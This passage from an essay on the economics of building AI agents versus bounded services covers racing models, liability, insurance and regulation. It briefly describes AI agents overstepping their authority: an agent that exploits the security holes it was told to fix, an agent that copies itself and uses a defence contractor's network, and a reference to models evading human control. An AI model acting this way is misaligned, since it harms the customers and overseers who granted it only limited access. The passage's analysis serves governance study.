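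If the technology adds 1.8 percentage points to growth, the best plan takes almost 60 years to adopt it. The better technology is adopted more slowly partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total benefit, so a few years' delay at the start loses relatively little of that benefit.

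Firms in the model reason the same way but count only the damage they suffer themselves, so they adopt too early. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform.

A developer that ignores the harm from a catastrophe may have no reason to find out whether its agent is safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent's design is bound to cause a catastrophe and an 80% chance that it is harmless. A harmless agent is worth 10 to the developer, a service is worth 4, and a perfect test of the design costs 1. With the test, the developer builds the agent if the design passes and the service if it fails, for an expected value of 7.8. A developer that counts a catastrophe as a loss of 50 won't build the agent untested, so the test raises its expected value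 from 4 to 7.8. A developer that counts no loss from a catastrophe can expect 8 from the untested agent, so it skips the test.

The argument for waiting depends on how people learn about the danger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, they learn at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) argues that if people discover harms mainly by using AI, society should generally adopt it faster, especially if it can reverse the decision later. This is persuasive for harms that people can see and survive, such as bad effects on schools, but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from it. Years without a disaster are also weaker evidence of safety than in the model if each new AI system is much more capable than the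 last, because the safety of an old system is little evidence that a new one is safe.

If AI would save lives, delaying it would let people die, and Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. In his models the best delay is usually a few years at most. They favour an early launch if progress on safety is very fast, because the system is soon safe enough, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He expects a pause to be most useful after a superintelligent system is ready, when researchers can test the system itself, so he recommends reaching that stage quickly and then deploying slowly. He adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. A developer without rivals would at least be free to do so.

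### Doubts about the calculation

The most obvious weakness is the probability. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". At 1%, his logarithmic planner runs the AI for 40 years. At 2%, it shuts the AI down at once, because the yearly cost is 12% of consumption and the gain is 10%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. In the invented example, a developer that counts the loss as 110 would be exactly at its limit at 5% and far over it at 10%.

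A company that wants to build an agent can therefore nearly always find a respectable risk estimate low enough to justify it. If its limit is 10% and its staff disagree about whether the risk is 8% or 12%, no available evidence will settle the disagreement, and those who favour the project have a strong reason to prefer the lower number. The formula is more useful for identifying the assumptions behind a decision. A developer with *A* at 10 and *S* at 4 that goes ahead despite a 20% risk must be counting the loss as no more than 20, or twice the value of a successful agent, and its directors could be asked whether they believe that.

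The value placed on a life is also uncertain. The $10 million figure comes from the small risks people take in ordinary life, but many who would accept $10,000 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of death would refuse any sum for certain death. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's risk is the same. He notes that many people consider the risk of extinction worse, which would lower the limits.

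A deeper objection is that the developer has no right to make this choice for everybody else. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, but unlike the patient, people outside the company can't refuse. They would also disagree about how much risk to accept. In Jones's first model, with *γ* at 2, someone with average US consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% in return for 10% growth. Someone with half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much only 0.8%. Bostrom says that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than people who are comfortable. Any single decision therefore imposes a risk that some people would reject, or denies others a chance that they would take.

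Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it as support for going faster. The reply was that the interests of people now alive are one part of a fuller moral view, and that working out what they imply is worthwhile. That is reasonable as philosophy, but it doesn't give a company permission to gamble, because showing that a gamble would benefit people on average doesn't settle who may take it on their behalf.

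It is also doubtful that companies decide this way. Frontier developers' published safety frameworks list which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, but don't include a comparison of a project's profit with the chance of disaster. A manager who follows such a framework might stop or approve a project when the formula implies the opposite.

Developers also usually move from a service to an agent in small steps, such as extending a product's time limit, connecting it to more software, or dropping an approval step. Suppose a developer that counts the loss as 50 takes ten equal steps, each with a 2% risk. If it compares each step's risk with its 10% limit for the whole project, it will approve all ten and run a total risk of 18%. To be consistent, it would have to compare each step's risk with that step's gain. Each gain is a tenth of the total, so the limit for each step would be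 about 1%, and the developer would refuse the first one.

Finally, a developer's computing contracts can lower the value of the service. If revenue from services can't cover the contracts and choosing the service means bankruptcy, *S* falls from 4 to 0. The same developer's limit then rises from 10% to 17%, even though the danger and the developer's opinion of it haven't changed.

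## How does a rival change the decision?

A developer that builds services rather than an agent may lose customers to a rival's agent. Avoiding agents also no longer rules out a catastrophe, because the rival may cause one. Both effects can push a developer towards building an agent, but they don't sway every developer.

### The example with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose between a general agent and services, again with invented figures. If both sell services, each earns 4. If only one builds an agent, it earns 10 and the other earns 1. If both build agents, they share the market and earn 6 each. The risk of catastrophe is 10% with one agent and 15% with two. The second agent adds less risk than the first because the developers use similar methods, so a dangerous flaw in one agent is likely to be in the other too. A catastrophe wipes out both developers' earnings, and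 each counts it as a further loss of *L*, whoever caused it.

If the rival sells services, the developer faces the same choice as one with no rivals, so it builds when *L* is below 50. If the rival builds, the two options are worth:

Building: 0.85 × 6 − 0.15 × *L* = 5.1 − 0.15*L*

Selling services: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × *L* = 0.9 − 0.1*L*

Building is now better whenever *L* is below 84. A developer that puts the loss below 50 therefore builds regardless of what its rival does, and one that puts it above 84 never builds. A developer that puts it between 50 and 84 builds only if it expects its rival to build.

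| What happens | Value if *L* = 20 | Value if *L* = 60 | Value if *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sell services | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The developer alone builds an agent | 7 | 3 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds an agent | −1.1 | −5.1 | −9.1 |
| Both build agents | 2.1 | −3.9 | −9.9 |

With *L* at 20, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get 2.1 instead of the 4 they would get if both held back. A promise to hold back wouldn't help by itself, because each would gain by breaking it.

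With *L* at 60, the two developers are in an assurance game, where each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. There are two stable outcomes. Either both hold back and get 4 each, or both build and get −3.9 each. In the second, each developer expects to lose by building, but would lose more by selling services while the other built. This can happen even if neither is greedy or reckless, as long as each expects the other to build.

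The two developers may also weigh the loss differently. If one counts it as 20 and the other as 60, the first builds whatever the other does. The second then builds too, though it would have held back if the first had. A developer that counts the loss as 100 would hold back even if its rival built.

### Trust and exposure

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave a more general version of this problem while all three worked at OpenAI. Each of two companies can cooperate, by investing enough in responsible development, or defect. If a company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

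*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *a* is the value of mutual cooperation, *b* of cooperating alone, *c* of defecting alone and *d* of mutual defection. In the two-developer example with *L* at 60, holding back is the better choice if the rival is at least 55% likely to hold back. With *L* at 80, just over 6% is enough, so developers who are more worried can cooperate with much less trust in their rival.

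Besides trust, Askell and colleagues list four factors that make companies more likely to cooperate: gaining more from mutual cooperation, losing less by cooperating alone, gaining less by defecting alone, and losing more when everyone defects. The loss from cooperating alone matters a great deal in the example. If a developer selling services against an agent earned 3 instead of 1, it would match a rival's agent only if *L* were below 48, rather than 84. A developer with *L* at 60 would then sell services whatever its rival did. Keeping customers for its services can therefore free a cautious developer from having to build an agent when a rival does.

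Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge that it may not, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also admit that cooperation comes in degrees, that companies may neglect safety without meaning to, and that a company can't always tell whether a rival has kept its word. To find the worst case, they assume that companies care only about profit, but they warn that this assumption can be self-fulfilling.

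### When rivals can see and respond

In the example, each developer chooses once without seeing what the other does. Real developers watch each other for years, and Askell and colleagues note that repeated play can make a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game. If a rival would match any agent immediately, a developer that counts the loss as 20 gets 2.1 from building instead of 7, so it does better to keep selling services for 4.

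*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's does. The paper compares racing at full speed forever with pacing, in which a leader that isn't too far ahead of safety knowledge lets both that knowledge and its rival catch up.

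The result depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous a race would be:

- Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), racing is stable and permanent pacing is impossible.
- Between that limit and (1 − *g*) × *α*, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*) × *α*, pacing is stable and racing is not.

These zones resemble those in the two-developer example. If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is a half, the limits are 0.5 and 1. The middle zone, where a firm's choice depends on what it expects of its rival, has a width of (1 − *g*) × *β*. This zone narrows as *β* falls, so rivals matter less when each firm's progress does little harm to the other's profits. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because racing then has a smaller growth advantage over pacing.

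The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so even selfish companies might hold back. But both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, while real developers disagree about how much capability is safe. A developer that thinks the threshold is higher may look to its rival as if it is breaking a deal.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. In another version of the model, each firm sees its rival's new capability only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed delay. At intermediate levels of risk, firms keep pacing only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay gives a cheating firm a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the two-developer example with *L* at 20, suppose a cheating developer gets 7 while it is alone and 2.1 once its rival catches up. Cheating is the better choice if the developer can stay alone for more than about 39% of the time. Developers'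 most capable internal models may therefore matter more for trust than the products they sell.

### Trading safety for speed

Rivals can also make a developer build the same kind of system less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

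A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1, where *μ* is how much capability matters relative to cutting corners in deciding who wins. More teams and more enmity reduce safety, while a larger *μ* raises it because teams gain less from cutting corners.

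Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
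| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More knowledge of the teams' capabilities raises the risk here because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own. And when capability matters a lot and is private, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut safety.

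The finding about information depends on an assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption in a model of states racing to use a dangerous military technology. They found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety to win when they learn they are close. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead is nearly decisive. Races became more dangerous when they also let the losers' precautions affect the risk, partly because states relied on one another's safety efforts.

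A lead in commercial AI seems less decisive than in the race Armstrong and colleagues describe, since customers can switch to a newer model and open-weight models keep catching up. Openness about capabilities is therefore more likely to help companies than the 2013 result suggests, especially as Fudenberg and Koh find that rivals need it to hold each other to a slower pace. If AI research becomes largely automated and a few weeks' lead is enough to win, the 2013 warning about openness would be more relevant.

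### More than one rival

Adding rivals usually makes a race riskier, as in most of Armstrong and colleagues' cases. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The two developers that both build when *L* is 60 are in the same position.

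Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attached illustrative numbers to the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| Who sets the pace | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
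| A common rule that maximizes the labs' joint profit | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |

Each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and a faster lab is also more likely to win the commercial prize. Gan calculates that a racing lab would accept another month of delay only if this reduced the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.083, whereas a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough under a common rule. Competition for the prize accounts for most of the difference.

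The row for three labs is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at that speed. The joint-profit rule would leave only 0.06% of the labs' computing power for capability research, which is close to a ban. The numbers are more useful for showing that even profit-seeking labs could want a common limit than for predicting how long a race would last.

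Competition can also slow developers down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms seeking a first-mover advantage may deploy too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost. Like other ways of learning from early use, waiting helps a firm only against harms it survives.

### People and language models in a simulated race

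The models so far assume that developers calculate well. Evolutionary models instead follow a population of teams in which strategies that earn more become more common. *To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, presents one such model. Safe teams pay an extra cost *c* and develop at speed 1, while unsafe teams avoid the cost and develop at a higher speed *s*. In the version in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), two teams divide a benefit *b* each round in proportion to their speeds.

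If *b* is 4, *c* is 1 and *s* is 1.5, a safe team earns 1 per round against another safe team and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe team earns 2.4 against a safe team and 2 against another unsafe one. Whatever its rival does, a team earns more in the short run by being unsafe, so only a later penalty can make safety worthwhile. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers discover the unsafe team's conduct and refuse its products. With the same numbers, and ignoring any later accident, a team facing a safe rival no longer gains by being unsafe once that chance reaches about 58%.

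Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race of this kind in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the risk rose with their share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

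The experiment didn't confirm the preregistered predictions. People didn't choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to their opponent's choices. In the fullest statistical model, the odds that a person would make an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had made one in the previous round.

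The evidence that falling behind causes unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players in a pair had just played safe, the player who was further behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, finds cases in which the state that is behind avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. This happens when the rivals are only moderately hostile or that state isn't very capable.

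The setback in the experiment also falls only on the player who took the risk, so a safe player never suffers from an opponent's disaster. A developer with *L* at 60 cares what its rival does mainly because the rival's disaster would hurt it too. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy unsafe behaviour than that they would race towards a shared catastrophe. The players also made individual choices in a short game, without a company's investors, staff or safety team.

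Language models aren't a good substitute for human players. When frontier models played the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), they chose more extreme policies and varied less than people had. A simulated race between AI players could therefore make real competitors look more predictable than they are.

### "Someone else will build it anyway"

If a rival is going to build a dangerous agent regardless, a developer can argue that it should count only the added risk, meaning how much its own agent raises the total chance of catastrophe. In the two-developer example, a second agent raises that chance from 10% to 15%. With *L* at 60, this adds 3 to the developer's expected loss, while building raises its expected earnings by 4.2, from 0.9 to 5.1. The developer is therefore better off building, although it would have refused if the rival had held back.

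Dziuda describes the same reasoning in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The argument is stronger for a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival. If customers switched from the rival's agent to a safer one, the total risk might even fall.

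The argument is weaker if the agents' risks are independent. If each agent has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk with two agents is 19% instead of 15%. A developer facing a rival's agent should then build only if *L* is below 44, compared with 50 when the rival holds back. The rival makes building slightly less attractive because the second agent adds almost as much risk as the first but earns less. Anyone who says that a catastrophe will happen with or without them therefore has to explain why the two projects would fail together.

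Counting only added risk also leaves part of the total risk uncounted. When both developers build, each can truthfully say that its own agent adds 5 percentage points, but the total risk is 15%, not 10%. If the two agents shared exactly the same flaw, neither would add to the risk from the other, so both developers could call their projects harmless even though the two projects created all of the risk.

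A developer's choice can also affect whether its rival builds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make this argument, mainly about nations, in *Against racing to AGI*. A country that races may convince its opponent that racing is necessary and mutual restraint is impossible. Holding back makes the opponent less likely to race, and the country can still use deterrence or offer an agreement that both sides can verify.

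Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show the disagreement as a series of payoff tables, in which only the order of the numbers matters. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which a side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 for holding back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. Racing is then no better than restraint if the other side holds back, though it still yields 1 instead of 0 if the other side races. Their paper takes no position on what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race regardless.

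How much influence a developer needs over its rival depends on *L*. Suppose the rival will certainly build if the developer does, but may hold back if the developer holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival does the same is above 13% when *L* is 60, or above 63% when *L* is 20. The reply is therefore much more persuasive to a developer that is already worried. It also works only if the rival can see the restraint before making its own choice.

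Models differ on how rivals would respond to one lab's restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to caution should lead competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, small steps towards restraint make rivals slow down if the prize for winning is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, but speed up if it is small. Even when rivals slow down, one lab's restraint achieves much less in this model than a rule that binds every lab. In the experiment, players were less likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had played safe, which is mildly encouraging.

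Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment and the many openly available models. That claim is harder to defend for companies. In its share filing, as Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic already treats falling behind in AI-assisted research as a way to lose to rivals. If a company in that position doesn't build an agent, somebody else probably will eventually. But safety research and defences may be better if the agent arrives two years later, so a developer that builds now has to count the lost time as well as the added risk.

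### The unilateralist's curse

Having more developers can increase the risk of a catastrophe even when they aren't competing. Suppose ten developers all want to avoid a catastrophe and are considering the same dangerous project. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the member most optimistic about the project decides whether it happens, and that member is especially likely to be mistaken.

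With two developers, the chance of a mistake is 19%, and with five it is 41%. The figures would be lower if the developers tended to make the same mistakes, for instance because they all relied on the same safety test. If their judgments always agreed, the chance would stay at 10% however many developers there were.

One remedy is for a developer to treat other developers' refusals as evidence. Suppose a project is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each developer judges it correctly 90% of the time. A developer that judges it safe should put the chance of danger at 10%. If it then learns that two equally reliable developers independently judged the project dangerous, it should raise its estimate to 90%. In practice, the developer may not know why the others held back, since they could have lacked money or seen no market. Rivals also have good reasons to keep their safety findings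 and plans to themselves.

Another remedy is to require several developers to agree before any of them goes ahead. If at least two of the ten had to judge the project safe, the chance of a mistake would fall from 65% to 26%. Requiring all ten to agree would almost eliminate these mistakes, but would also block many safe projects. If each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe project dangerous, at least one would veto it 65% of the time. The rule would also have to be enforced on developers that disagree, and agreements between competitors can violate antitrust law.

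The curse is worse when the developers are also rivals. In an assurance game, one developer's mistake gives the others a reason to build, even if they judged the danger correctly. With *L* at 60, a developer that would otherwise have sold services would respond to its rival's mistaken launch by building its own agent, and the risk would rise from 10% to 15%.

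## Do liability, regulation and customers reward the safer choice?

Courts, regulators, insurers and customers can make a dangerous agent less profitable, which gives even a developer that cares only about money some reason to avoid building one. In the formula for the highest acceptable risk, (*A* − *S*) / (*A* + *L*), the threat of lawsuits raises *L*, the loss the developer counts from a catastrophe. Customers who pay extra for caution raise *S*, the value of services. But a developer can often satisfy these groups by adding a safeguard to its agent, such as an approval step or a log of its actions. That may make the agent safer, but it gives the developer no reason to build services instead.

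### How liability law applies to agents

Suppose the insurer's general agent destroys thousands of claims records while reorganizing a database. In the United States, people who lose money could sue the developer for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 rule, leaving out a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. If an approval step costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million loss from 1% to 0.2%, it prevents an expected $4 million of harm a year, so the developer would be negligent to leave it out.

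The claimants could also use product liability law, which can hold a seller responsible for a defective product even if the seller was careful. In many states, they would have to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the harm, and they could argue that the developer should have sold bounded services instead. But courts are usually reluctant to condemn a whole category of product, and the claimants could more easily prove that the agent should have asked before deleting records. Product liability therefore gives developers more reason to add safeguards than to give up agents.

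*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it could face both kinds of claim over its autonomous agents. Anthropic added that it is legally unsettled whether AI systems are products or services. In law, a service is work that one party does for another, such as a doctor's treatment, so even a general agent might count as one. The distinction matters because strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, generally covers only products.

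Anthropic's contracts limit its liability, but the company has warned that these limits may not be "enforceable or adequate" for what agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Its agents can work for days with deep access to a customer's systems, and any deletions or payments they make may be hard to reverse.

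Selling services instead of agents could expose a developer to fewer liability claims. A patch-writing service that stops after an hour has less chance to do damage than an agent with permanent administrator access. If two patches work separately but break the system together, the customer that connected the services may be at fault. This is a financial advantage of services, although part of it comes from shifting liability to the customer. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has suggested that developers or the users who instruct agents will be liable, but he also asked whether an innocent user should pay for an unforeseen result.

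It may also be hard to find out which AI caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who asks Claude to improve a home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Months later, the FBI discovers that the home has been using a defence contractor's network, and nobody can tell which AI chose that route.

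Arbel and colleagues argue that the law must connect each AI's actions to a person, and must also penalize AIs directly, because an agent may do harm without telling anyone. They propose an "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. Damages would come out of the A-corp's money and computing power, which its AIs need for their goals. A-corps could make agents easier to govern, but they wouldn't encourage developers to choose services. An A-corp also couldn't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

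### The suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable, that it can reinforce delusions and encourage self-harm, and that the company misled consumers about the chatbot's safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI says it has introduced parental controls and other protections for young users.

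The states' suits against OpenAI mainly concern a chatbot that talks to people, so they are weak evidence about liability for an agent that acts. *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* (Campbell, 2026) reports that they also cover the company's recent trouble with rogue agents. The suits rest on consumer protection law, and OpenAI could answer much of the complaint with clearer warnings and better safeguards. But some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the models can be shown to be aligned with human values, which could limit the systems OpenAI builds for its own research.

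Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, may reveal more about liability. It includes claims of negligence and strict liability, names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court found a million violations, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion.

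*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that states won $942 million from Meta with a similar legal strategy, which suggests a more modest possible cost. OpenAI takes in about that much in a week at its October revenue rate. Dozens of private suits could add to the bill, but OpenAI could afford a single award of that size.

### Damage that no company can pay for

A company can't pay out more than it has, so liability discourages moderate accidents better than catastrophes. Suppose a developer has assets of $1 trillion. If it runs a 10% risk of an accident that costs $0.5 trillion, its expected bill is $50 billion. A 1% risk of a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion carries twenty times as much expected harm, but the developer can pay at most $1 trillion, so its expected bill is only $10 billion. It therefore saves more money by preventing the smaller accident.

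The same limit applies to the choice between agents and services. Because of it, the company in the earlier example, which expected $2 trillion from an agent, would accept an almost 40% risk of catastrophe, however large the damage. A company also could not be held liable for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI causes an accident its developer can pay for, courts should add punitive damages for the larger disaster the developer risked. Suppose one catastrophe costing $10 trillion is expected for every 1,000 accidents of a certain kind. Punitive damages of $10 billion per accident would make developers pay the full expected cost of the catastrophe before it happens.

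Weil's method would require the court to estimate how often such accidents lead to catastrophe, and nobody has good data on this. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the accident did $10 million of harm, Weil's method would require punitive damages of a thousand times the compensation. The method also depends on smaller accidents happening first.

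Weil also suggested compulsory insurance, which would make a developer pay before any accident. Suppose a developer needs a $100 billion policy, and its insurer puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 1% for a general agent and 0.2% for a set of services. The agent would cost at least $800 million more a year to insure. This would reward the developer for choosing services, as long as the insurer could tell how much safer they were.

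Developers may not be able to buy insurance that covers a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic warns that the losses could exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Smaller losses can also exceed a developer's cover. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

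Since 1957, US law has required nuclear plant operators to carry private insurance. If an accident at one plant costs more than its insurance covers, all the operators must share the excess, up to a cap. A similar rule for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, but losses above the cap would remain uncovered.

### What insurers do now

Businesses that use AI agents usually depend on ordinary cyber or general liability policies. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most cyber insurers are clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it. The insurer QBE still covers the loss if an agent's mistake leads to a conventional cyber incident.

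Insurance cover is less certain when an agent does damage with access it was supposed to have. For example, a company might tell an agent to fix security holes, and the agent might exploit one of them and expose private data. Many policies are written for outside attackers or unauthorized access, but this case would involve no outside attacker and perhaps no unauthorized access at the start. Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on.

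General liability insurers have moved further towards excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, has produced three optional exclusions. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes a lawyer who sees more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. They apply to generative AI whatever its goals or freedom to act, so a translation service built on a language model would probably lose cover along with a general agent.

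One insurance exclusion under discussion would affect design more directly. If an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision by itself, some insurers may not treat the loss as a cyber event. Customers would then have to cover the loss themselves or persuade the developer to. This would make autonomous agents less attractive than tools, but it could also affect a bounded service that releases its own patches.

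New insurance products mostly reward safeguards. The start-up Harbor wants to monitor a company's agents, block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, according to Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026). But insurers may not yet know which safeguards deserve a discount. In the same article, Erin Kenneally says that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents, though she has a commercial interest in that claim because her company wants to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk.

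Better insurance could even increase the use of agents. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies proposes policies to build an AI insurance market that would speed adoption. A business that avoids agents because it fears an uninsured loss might use them if it could insure against that loss.

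### What regulation requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, report on the risks of each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is a small penalty for a company like OpenAI that takes in that much revenue about every ten minutes.

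The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $1.5 billion for OpenAI at its October revenue rate. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the European market, which could cost the developer much more.

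Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act separates agents from services. A developer that used enough computing power to train a translation system would have the same basic duties as one that trained a general agent. Autonomy still affects some details. SB 53 counts a model's evasion of human control as a possible cause of catastrophe, and it requires a developer's safety framework to cover models used internally. The AI Act lists autonomy and access to tools among the reasons for classifying a model as a systemic risk, but the leading models already qualify because of the computing power used to train them.

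An agent may therefore require more tests and safeguards, but a developer that meets these requirements can still sell it. These laws still have an advantage over voluntary caution. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the EU's requirements raise the minimum standard for several developers at once. A cautious developer loses fewer customers by following a rule that its rivals must also follow.

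### When competition law prevents a slowdown

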